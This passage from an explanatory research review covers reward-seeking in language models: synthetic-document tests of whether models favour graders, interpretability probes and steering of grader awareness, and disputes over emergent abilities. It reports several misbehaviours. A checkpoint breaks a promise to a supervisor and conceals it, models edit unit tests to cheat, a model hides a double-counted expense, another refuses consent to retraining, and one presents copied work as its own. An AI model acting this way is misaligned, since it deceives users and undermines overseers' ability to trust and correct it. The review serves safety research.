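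Højmark and colleagues used documents that describe what each authority rewards but never show a model acting on it. This avoids a weakness of the documents that Hu and colleagues at Anthropic used, which described Claude's own behaviour and so gave models a character to imitate. Hu and colleagues' pro-hacking set was also larger than their anti-hacking set, with 149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million. Højmark and colleagues matched the sizes of their sets to within about 500 tokens.

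### Why one belief isn't enough

At first, the researchers instilled only one authority's preference at a time, using documents about that authority. They expected each model to respond most to documents about the authority they had trained it to please, but its style changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

The models' written reasoning explains why. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership and then trained on documents about an EU law that favoured comprehensions. It used comprehensions because it reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the law. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. A model that wants to help users could similarly infer, from its belief that graders reward comprehensions, that users like them too. Its behaviour would then depend on that belief even though it was trying to serve the user. Teaching the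 model that users prefer for-loops blocks this inference. It also ensures that both copies train on documents about both styles, so familiarity with one style can't produce the gap.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but a model might not believe them, because the beliefs are false and often implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. The model might also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that a stated grader preference was a trap.

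The researchers tried the less demanding method anyway. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader's stated preference, but the shift didn't consistently grow with training. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between the grader and leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. For GPT-5.5, adding one line of metadata to the user's message changed the gaps from 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5.

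Højmark and colleagues conclude that stating preferences in the prompt can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints by how strongly they seek reward. They think the late checkpoint's reasoning about evaluations distorts the result, and they found that this checkpoint also follows instructions less reliably in general. But they argue this partly because the prompt results contradict the increase in reward-seeking they expected, and the main evidence for that increase comes from the document method. A sceptic could say the two methods simply give conflicting results for the same checkpoints.

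Testing each method on known preferences doesn't settle the disagreement, because the prompt method correctly identified which authority the researchers had instructed a model to favour. The better argument for using documents is that the prompt then contains no stated conflict for the model to recognise.

### A promise to a supervisor

The most striking result comes from an honesty evaluation called Broken Promises Coding, in which the model needs a particular editing tool to finish a programming task. To get the necessary permissions, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It then has to either break the promise or fail the task.

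One copy of each checkpoint trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy trained on documents in which these two preferences are swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
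| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Percentage points can understate an effect when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. For their coding-style results, Højmark and colleagues therefore use log-odds. If R₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it, and R₂ is the rate when the grader prefers the opposite, the gap is:

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 95% to 98%, because both multiply the odds by about 2.7. The researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which prevents infinite values when a behaviour always or never occurs.

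They report the promise test only in percentages, but the conversion is simple. It leaves out the small adjustment, which makes little difference with about 300 samples per condition:

Late checkpoint: ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2

Early checkpoint: ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.75

Changing the belief about what the grader rewards multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one.

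In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It considered whether the task was a test of honesty, then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and that keeping its promise would make them fail. It made the promise, used the tool and didn't tell the user that it had broken the promise. The researchers chose this example by hand, but in Log Falsification they also found a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

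The rates from before the document training make the result harder to interpret. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than the original. For the late checkpoint, the 87% rate was close to the original's. So learning that the grader rewards completion didn't make the late checkpoint less honest, and most of the gap came from the opposite belief making it more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents drew attention to honesty and promises. The late checkpoint might also have already assumed that its grader rewards finished tasks, so those documents would have added little.

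The honesty documents contrast the grader only with OpenAI's leadership. Without a comparison between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the promise test can't show whether the larger gap is specific to graders. The coding-style experiments include that comparison.

### Coding style across 14 evaluations

For each checkpoint, the researchers finetuned 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then measured coding style in 14 evaluations. Four were short Python problems, the promise task, coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, and longer programming exercises from an existing benchmark (Agentic Coding). In the other ten, the model had an opportunity to misbehave while writing code, for example by disabling a monitor, but the researchers scored only its style.

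On average, the grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoint against all three rivals. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. For each pairing, the researchers calculated the probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint, given the answers they had sampled:

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
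|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken Promises Coding | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic Coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across the 14 evaluations and three grader pairings, the probability exceeds 0.95 in 27 of 42 cases, compared with 6 of 42 for the control pairings. For the overall average, the control probabilities are 0.623, 0.980 and 0.835. The 0.980 is for users against EU law and suggests that this gap probably rose too. But these probabilities measure confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, and the changes in the control gaps were small.

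The evidence of an increase is weakest for Agentic Coding, although it is probably the closest of the 14 scenarios to ordinary programming work. The researchers added ten of the other scenarios because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The average therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for everyday coding.

The probabilities also leave out uncertainty from differences between finetuning runs. They account for the limited number of sampled answers, but each rate comes from a single finetuned copy. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model with an earlier version of the method, and the final rates were within 4 percentage points of each other. However, any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent sets could produce more variation.

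The flat control gaps also don't completely rule out a general increase in responsiveness to authorities. Suppose the grader's influence on the early checkpoint is 2 and every other authority's is 1. If training doubles these values, the grader gap grows from 1 to 2 and the gaps between the others stay at zero, even though the model has become more responsive to every authority. Testing this would require a separate measure of how strongly the model responds to each authority, which is difficult because of belief transfer.

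### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint's written reasoning mentions the content of the documents more often. In the ten added evaluations, among the answers with the longest reasoning, about 1% of the early checkpoint's answers and 11% of the late one's did so. The larger gap could therefore reflect better recall in the middle of a task.

To check this, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference and didn't confuse the authorities. The probability of an increase was still at least 0.997 for every grader pairing. But in each of the ten added evaluations, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. Only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations had enough answers left to compare. The few early answers that mention a preference may also be unusual in other ways.

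Several other explanations fit the data less well:

- **Longer reasoning.** The late checkpoint still had the larger grader gap when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length.
- **The log-odds scale.** The average grader gap also rose in percentage points.
- **Better knowledge of the documents.** When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly.
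- **More believable claims about the grader.** The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, by 0.2 to 0.9 points on a 20-point scale, but the drop was similar for all authorities. These ratings are weak evidence, because a model's stated opinion of a document may not show how strongly training on it instilled a belief.

A link between graders and programming is harder to rule out. A model that becomes a better programmer may think more about what good code requires, and that may be more closely related to the idea of a grader than to that of a user or an executive. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so. The increase across the ten added evaluations is some evidence against the programming explanation, although those evaluations also involve writing code.

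The written reasoning also complicates the claim that the model sides with the grader against others. In the four main evaluations, the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned the other authorities' preferences and mentioned the grader's much more often. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotes but didn't recall that leadership preferred double quotes. It used single quotes, so its behaviour apparently depended on a belief about the grader, as the definition of reward-seeking requires. But it didn't weigh the two preferences and choose the grader's over its developer's, as it seems to have done in the promise transcript.

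### Checking the method on known preferences

To test whether the method identifies the right authority, the researchers finetuned three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. They generated examples in which the model faced conflicting preferences and chose the target authority's option. They then rewrote the reasoning in these examples to present pleasing that authority as the model's own goal, and trained on the result. When asked directly, the model trained to please the grader named its target 99% of the time, compared with 82% for the users model and 94% for the leadership model.

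On short Python problems, the document method identified the correct authority for all three models. For the model trained to please the grader, the grader's lead over users on comprehensions was 81 percentage points. The method also worked in the other three main evaluations for the model trained to please the grader and the one trained to please leadership.

The method worked less well for the model trained to please users, which had slightly negative gaps against the grader in those three evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this model had learned its new preference less thoroughly than the others. Training still moved the gap towards users in all four evaluations, which suggests that changes in the gap are more informative than its sign. A growing gap is better evidence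 that the grader's influence has increased, although a positive gap doesn't prove that a model favours its grader overall.

These artificial preferences may also be shallower than any that develop during long reinforcement learning. The researchers used fairly few examples to instill them, so detecting them doesn't guarantee that the method will measure a deeper tendency accurately.

### Models that learned to cheat

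Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The grader accepted any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues reused their existing documents and training settings on these models unchanged.

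| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are grader gaps for comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the three rivals. With users as the only rival, the gap rose from 29 to 83 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 0 to 7 points for Kimi K2.5. The larger increase for gpt-oss-120b fits what Redwood had independently reported, that its gpt-oss-120b model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

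The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the models also changed their coding style to suit the grader. Learning to exploit a reward seems to have made both models more responsive to beliefs about graders in general. A policy can exploit its reward without representing it, as the earlier gridworld agents apparently did. But these results suggest that learning to cheat can strengthen reward-seeking in a language model that already knows what graders are.

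When the researchers asked the modified gpt-oss-120b simple questions about the documents, about a quarter of its answers in one experiment contained no usable preference. In these cases, it typically tried to search a code repository or the web for information about graders, although it had access to neither.

Kimi K2.5's smaller increase could have several causes. The researchers used documents about OpenAI for both models, and OpenAI's grader and leadership are less relevant to Kimi K2.5. In Broken Promises Coding, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote code that catches errors, whichever authority preferred such code, so that style choice provided little information. It also mentioned the relevant documents in only about 1% of those answers. A small gap could therefore mean that the grader's preferences don't influence the model, or that the model didn't recall the documents describing them.

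### Recall, document bias and narrow tasks

Low recall was a problem throughout the study. In early experiments, models could answer questions about the documents but often failed to use the information in a task. The researchers made the beliefs more prominent by removing a marker that usually labels synthetic documents in training and by leaving out ordinary text, but recall remained low in some evaluations.

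Training on two opposing sets of documents can also suppress one of the beliefs. The model trained to please leadership correctly recalled EU law's preference only 27% of the time after training on both sets, but 100% of the time after training on the EU documents alone. In 18% of its answers in a follow-up test, it remembered both preferences but gave leadership's choice when asked about EU law, so its preferred authority affected even its answers to factual questions.

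The researchers revised the documents and training settings many times before they got reliable results. If another model showed no grader gap, it would be unclear whether the model was not seeking reward or the method had failed. Repeated revision can also bias a method towards the results researchers expect, although the tests on Redwood's models reduce this risk somewhat because the settings were already fixed.

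Documents about one authority might also be more persuasive or positive than documents about another. Højmark and colleagues argue that such differences could bias the size of a gap but couldn't explain a change between checkpoints, since every checkpoint trained on the same documents. Their argument holds only if the checkpoints respond to those differences in the same way, and the realism ratings are only a partial check on that. The document training might also change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs, and the researchers didn't compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of other tasks.

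Most of the tasks are short and fairly simple, and nearly all involve code, so the results may not apply to ordinary conversation or to projects that take days. The four authorities are also not the only possible influences on a model. The researchers didn't test OpenAI's written specification for how its models should behave, for example, which might have more influence than the grader.

### Training changed, but model size did not

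The o3 comparison covers a single training run in which the network's size stayed constant, so extra capacity can't explain the rise in the grader gap. More reinforcement learning is the most likely cause, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the number of updates from the effects of task variety or changes in the training data. One run also isn't enough to measure how much the result would vary if OpenAI repeated the training with different tasks or graders.

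The results for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 don't isolate the effect of model size, because the two models also differ in their developers and earlier training. A direct test would measure the grader gap in models of several sizes before and after the same reinforcement learning. It would also have to measure recall at each size, since a larger model might respond more strongly only because it uses the documents better.

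The researchers have published their synthetic documents, which makes it easier to repeat the experiments on open models. Repeating the main result would require checkpoints from OpenAI or from another large training run. Apollo Research lists the study by Højmark and colleagues alongside its own papers but has not listed a replication.

In an online discussion of the study, one commenter asked whether the method works only because developers haven't yet used such measurements in training, so models have had no reason to distrust this kind of document. One of the researchers agreed that this helps, and thought false documents might stop working on models with better self-reflection or a more coherent picture of the world. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers and found only one in which a model expressed suspicion that the information about graders was misleading, although a model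 could have doubts without writing them down.

Another commenter expected safety training to make models favour their developer, but pointed out that gpt-oss-120b had already received such training and still leaned towards the grader. The commenter also noted that a company's leadership is an odd source for a strict policy on quotation marks, which may weaken the leadership's influence in these tests. More broadly, they objected that the experiments measure only behaviour, and proposed looking for features inside the network that represent graders, then suppressing them to see whether the model acts differently.

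## Representations of reward inside the network

The commenter's proposal to find and suppress the features that represent graders involves working directly on a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute from an input. Activations may also reveal reasoning about a grader that the model never writes down. Højmark and colleagues treat such hidden reasoning as one of three kinds of evidence for reward-seeking, along with written reasoning and actions such as searching for grading scripts.

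### Reading a signal and changing it

Let h be the list of activations at one layer of a network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped function that does the conversion. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as CoinRun screens with and without a coin, then test the probe on new screens. A simpler method subtracts the average activations in one condition from the average in the other. The probe then measures how far new activations point along the resulting direction.

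A steering intervention changes the activations while the network runs:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α suppresses it. If behaviour then changes, the direction can influence what the network does.

A probe can detect a signal that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer of the CoinRun agent has two activations, h₁ for how close the wall is and h₂ for whether a coin is visible, and the next layer scores moving right as 2h₁ + 0h₂. A probe that reads h₂ detects coins perfectly, but raising h₂ from 0 to 5 leaves the score unchanged. More generally, if the next layer computes u·h, adding αw to h changes the result by α(u·w), which is zero when u and w are orthogonal.

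Steering can mislead too, because a large enough push in almost any direction disrupts a network. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, a safety document published with the model, researchers suppressed directions related to the model's awareness of being evaluated, which made its output somewhat worse in general. One random direction, included as a control, damaged the output so badly that they left it out of the comparison. A change in behaviour is therefore informative only if the output remains coherent and irrelevant directions don't produce the same change.

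### Expected reward, goal objects and graders

Even a signal that the network uses may not represent its grader. At least three different signals could look like a representation of reward:

| What the network represents | In CoinRun | In a coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | How likely the agent is to earn the 10 points from here | How likely the current solution is to pass |
| The goal object | Where the coin is | What the user asked the program to do |
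| The grader | The rule that pays for touching the coin | What the tests or the reward model check |

An estimate of expected reward needn't include information about where the reward comes from. A coding model could estimate expected reward from the difficulty of the problem, just as CoinRun's critic did from the wall. If the same program goes to a different grader, a representation of the grader should change, but a representation of the goal object should not. Of these three kinds of representation, only a representation of the grader could support reward-seeking.

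### Cheese and boxes

The clearest evidence that a network represents a goal object comes from a small network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the simulated mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

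In a layer about halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels that track the cheese. A channel is a grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze, and these channels were most active around the cheese. When the researchers raised the activation at a different place in one channel, the mouse often headed there, although the place was empty. In another test, they recorded how the activations differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse tend to ignore cheese in plain view.

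The mouse therefore used a representation of where the cheese was. But the researchers could only partly control where the mouse went, because the network stored the cheese's location in several places and the corner still attracted the mouse. The experiment doesn't show that the network represented reward, because the mouse could have been tracking only the cheese. The analysis focused on one fully trained network, so it can't show whether the channels depend on network size or when they appear in training.

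In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans instead of goals. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, with no search procedure or model of the game's rules built in.

For each square of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the agent's activations did better than probes on the picture of the board alone, so the activations apparently contained information about future moves that a linear probe couldn't extract from the picture. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a plan, which improved when the agent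 had extra computing time before its first move.

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the activations for squares on the long route. The agent usually took the long route. They also examined checkpoints and found that the plans emerged in the same period of training that the agent began to benefit from extra computing time. Their main results come from an agent of one size.

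This is some of the best evidence for the kind of learned search that Hubinger and colleagues described in theory. But it concerns how the agent finds a route, and doesn't show whether the agent's goal is to put boxes on targets or to get the reward for doing so.

### Predicting reward from text

Language models can represent expected reward without any reinforcement learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, using Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The model used a record of earlier choices and rewards in its prompt to make better choices in simple tasks, such as navigating a grid. Its parameters stayed fixed, so all of this learning took place within the prompt.

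Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from a quantity called the temporal difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward expected from the current state, r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the reward expected from the next state, and γ is the discount. If the learner expected 0.5, received nothing and reached a state worth 0.8, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. The positive error means the first state was better than the learner expected.

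Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features closely followed the temporal difference error. Intervening on these features worsened the model's choices and changed its later estimates of reward, so the model used this signal to solve the tasks.

The rewards here were numbers in a prompt, and the model had been trained only to predict text. Pretraining can therefore produce mechanisms for tracking reward, but these mechanisms tracked a score in the task, not the process that had trained the model. The main analysis used one trained model, and the researchers didn't measure how the signal changed with model size or training time.

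More recent work has found a similar estimate in models that solve problems through long written reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer in a model's reasoning was correct. When a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, correctness determines the reward, so a signal for correctness is also an estimate of expected reward. Stopping the reasoning once a probe gave a high probability that an answer was correct cut token use by 24% without reducing accuracy.

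The saving suggests the models made poor use of information they already had, since they often kept reasoning after reaching a correct answer. But the researchers used the probe to stop the model from outside and didn't steer its activations, so they didn't test whether the signal influences the model's own behaviour. They studied models of several sizes, but not in a way that isolates the effect of size.

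### Hidden grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

None of these signals represents the grader that scores the model during its own training. Anthropic looked for such a representation in Claude Opus 4.8 using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into short text descriptions. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning and, in each episode, recorded activations at 50 random tokens of the model's output. A Claude model then judged whether each NLA description reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric.

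In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. These signs appeared even while the model was writing ordinary code or text for the user. A second classifier flagged exploitative awareness, where the model adapts its behaviour to game the grader, in 0.5% of all episodes. That figure also includes episodes where the prompt did mention grading, so the share of exploitative cases among the 5% isn't necessarily a tenth.

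Small errors in this procedure could change the 5% figure considerably. Suppose one flagged description is enough to flag an episode, and the system wrongly flags one description in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the share of episodes it flags by mistake is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The procedure could also miss real cases. If awareness of the grader appears in only 0.5% of a model's tokens, a sample of 50 random tokens has a 22% chance of including one of them. Anthropic thinks the 5% figure may be too low, partly for this reason. Early experiments gave its researchers some confidence that the awareness wasn't just an artifact of the NLA, but they call the evidence preliminary and don't trust the method to give precise rates.

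The figure is an average over training, so it may not describe the finished model. Anthropic found signs of awareness throughout reinforcement learning but didn't report whether they became more common. It also didn't steer against these signs, so the Opus 4.8 results can't show whether they affected the model's behavior.

### Suppressing the representation in a version of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes how researchers measured grader awareness, tracked it across training and suppressed it. The two models are one network with two sets of safeguards. The researchers studied a version that differs in important ways from the released model, and Anthropic isn't confident that the trends they found apply to the released one.

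The researchers divided the coding environments by the risk that a policy would exploit a language-model grader. High-risk environments tended to use such a grader to score how the policy behaves and presents its work. The NLA detected much more grader awareness in these environments, and almost no exploitative awareness outside them. Most of the grader awareness was a passive belief that the work would be graded.

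Linear directions provided a second measurement. The researchers compared the activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" with those at the end of longer versions, which added, for example, that a language model would grade the code on its style. They subtracted one from the other to get a direction w, then calculated how closely the activations h from real episodes pointed along it:

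similarity = (h − h̄)·w / (|h − h̄| |w|)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations they collected, and a similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same. Similarity was higher in the high-risk environments, and within those it was higher in the episodes the NLA had flagged. The second comparison matters because a direction that only distinguished the two types of environment might not distinguish episodes within one type. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that had worked for Demircan and colleagues, failed to find grader awareness. Anthropic suspects the concept is too complex for the features the autoencoder had learned.

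Grader awareness increased over training, mainly in the high-risk environments. Passive awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also flagged more episodes as training continued, but always far fewer than the NLA. The monitor looked for references to guidelines or instructions that the task didn't contain, so it measured something slightly different from the NLA.

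The increase may have occurred because thinking about a grader earns more reward where the grader is easy to exploit, which matches the skill gap in *Physics of RL*. The policy may also have learned to recognise its training environments, but this should have raised awareness in the low-risk environments too, so it doesn't fully explain the pattern. However, the two groups of environments also have different prompts, and comparing checkpoints assumes that the NLA works equally well on every checkpoint.

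To test whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed three grader directions at every layer. They kept the steering weak enough to have a negligible effect on output quality, and used the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving as a control direction. They then counted three habits in the model's messages to users:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls;
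- drawing attention to its own good conduct;
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three habits became less common when the researchers suppressed grader awareness. The reward for behaviour in these environments also fell, and suppressing the direction most specific to exploiting a grader's taste in style reduced it most. The content of the code and the model's approach to the problems changed little.

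This is the closest any of these experiments comes to supporting the strongest of the four claims about modelling an objective, that behaviour changes when the representation does. The lower reward isn't separate evidence, because if the grader rewards these habits, anything that makes them rarer will reduce the reward. The control direction is about trains, which have nothing to do with code, so it tests for the general effects of steering but not for the effects of closely related ideas. The direction being tested might represent working for any demanding reader, and suppressing that idea could also make a model advertise its conduct less. A direction built from prompts about a strict client would be a better comparison.

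Anthropic also looked for grader awareness in real work and found little in transcripts of its own staff coding with the model. In a more controlled test, the researchers made training prompts look more like real use by adding more natural requests and parts of the software that real users work with. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. The training prompts must therefore also encourage these habits in some way other than through grader awareness, perhaps through a learned association with how the prompts look.

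Anthropic doesn't think the results are cause for concern about the model's alignment, because the effects were mostly on style and suppressing grader awareness produced no serious misbehaviour. It did warn that too much grader awareness could make training carry over less well to real use. Its researchers didn't run what they describe as the direct test of whether grader awareness promotes misbehaviour, which is to steer the model towards such awareness and see whether it exploits its tasks more.

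### Updates from later models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes how a Claude model used an NLA to investigate transcripts that other monitors had flagged as concerning. Most of the transcripts came from an early checkpoint. One of the most common findings was that the model being studied represented its task as having a grader or a hidden test. In one case, it was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to include both and mention the overlap. The NLA's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", and the model's final report gave the doubled total without mentioning the overlap.

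The example fits a model that left out the note because it expected the grader not to mind, but the model could also have forgotten the note for an unrelated reason. Anthropic didn't steer the model in this analysis. The transcripts were also selected for concerning behaviour, so they can't show how often such thoughts occur in ordinary transcripts.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 complicates the trend. Written grader awareness was present in most long agentic coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning and stayed roughly constant. The model may have picked up the habit in earlier training, which would leave less room for an increase. Written awareness also doesn't measure hidden awareness, so the two results don't directly conflict.

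In its September analysis, Anthropic separated long episodes from short ones because awareness was far more common in long episodes and episode length changed during training. It reported no such separation for the version of Mythos 5 that it studied in June. If episodes in the high-risk environments became longer, some of the increase there could reflect their length.

### Shared judges and missing comparisons

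An NLA can produce a description that fits the situation better than it fits the model's thinking. Anthropic warns about this in an example from Mythos 5. The model calmly refused to consent to retraining and disavowed sabotage, while the NLA described it as weighing sabotage. The conversation was about autonomy and retraining, which could have prompted the NLA's description. A coding exercise from a training environment could similarly prompt the word "grader". Probes don't always detect what their names suggest. In another Mythos 5 transcript, a probe for boredom flagged reward hacking in which the model copied from a reference solution and presented the result as good engineering.

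Anthropic built the models, chose the environments and made all the frontier measurements described here. It also used Claude models to judge the NLA's descriptions. In the June study, the judge was also given a summary of the training environment, which could have made it more likely to call awareness exploitative where the grader was known to be exploitable. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, makes a similar point about that model's assessment as a whole, arguing that evaluators drawn largely from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. The critique adds that this makes some of the conclusions more confident than the methods justify, but doesn't show that the model is unsafe.

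None of these studies compares grader representations in models of different sizes after the same training. The 5% figure for Opus 4.8 comes from a broad sample of its reinforcement learning, while the Mythos 5 analysis covers selected coding environments, so comparing their rates wouldn't reveal an effect of capability, let alone size. A proper comparison would also have to account for differences between probes, because a probe fitted to a larger network has more activations to draw on and could be more accurate even if the network made no more use of the information.

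## Whether the change comes at a threshold

Without a controlled comparison across model sizes, there is no direct evidence on whether a representation of the grader appears suddenly at some size. The indirect evidence is hard to interpret, partly because "threshold" can mean several things:

- a sudden jump in behaviour, as when one model almost never exploits its tests and a model twice as large almost always does;
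- the smallest model in which researchers can detect a representation of the grader;
- a tipping point in training, where two nearly identical starting points lead to very different policies.

A small model might represent its grader without acting on that representation, and a network can reach a tipping point even if its size never changes. The size of the smallest model found to have such a representation depends partly on how large a sample researchers examine, because a small sample can miss rare reasoning about graders.

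### How gradual change can look sudden

Suppose the log-odds that a model exploits its tests rise by one each time its size doubles:

| Parameters (billions) | Log-odds | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% |
| 2 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 8 | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 32 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |

Nothing special happens at any of these sizes, but the first doubling adds 3 percentage points and the fourth adds 23. A researcher who tested only the models with 2 and 32 billion parameters would see a jump from 5% to 73%. Reporting only whether a model exploits its tests more than half the time would make the change look even sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this effect more generally. If an underlying score grows smoothly, as a·log(size) + b, a benchmark that records only whether the score exceeds some cut-off still jumps from 0 to 1.

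This possibility is central to a long dispute about the abilities of language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which performance is close to random up to a critical scale and then rises well above it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They assume that a model's average error in predicting each token falls smoothly as its parameter count N grows, so that the probability of getting one token right is:

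p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c positive and α negative

Suppose a task counts as solved only when all L tokens are right. If each token is right with probability p and errors are independent, accuracy is about p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the expected number of wrong tokens steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

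Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump with model size, but the same answers improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong digits instead. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified.

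Many exploits are also all-or-nothing. To cheat on a coding task, a model may have to notice that a test is weak, find the file, edit it correctly and submit the result. Small improvements at each step could then produce a steep rise in successful cheating. A rise from 3% to 59% of attempts would matter to a developer, but it wouldn't show that anything inside the model had changed abruptly.

### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

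Some changes remain abrupt under finer measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and compared them by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. On four benchmarks of exam questions and mathematics problems, models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. For the two exam benchmarks, the researchers also used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and it too began to improve only around that loss.

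Performance began to improve once the loss was low enough, but it climbed gradually rather than jumping. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve, so the change wasn't tied to a particular size, and a smaller model could reach the same point by training on more text. Du and colleagues note that there is a critical size if every model sees the same amount of data, but that size changes with the amount of data.

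A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, lists other tasks where performance still jumps when measured with a continuous metric, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. That score divides the full range of performance by the square root of the median squared change in performance between models of neighbouring sizes. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, in order of size, get (90 − 5)/√100 = 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump, even though the last increase is 70 points.

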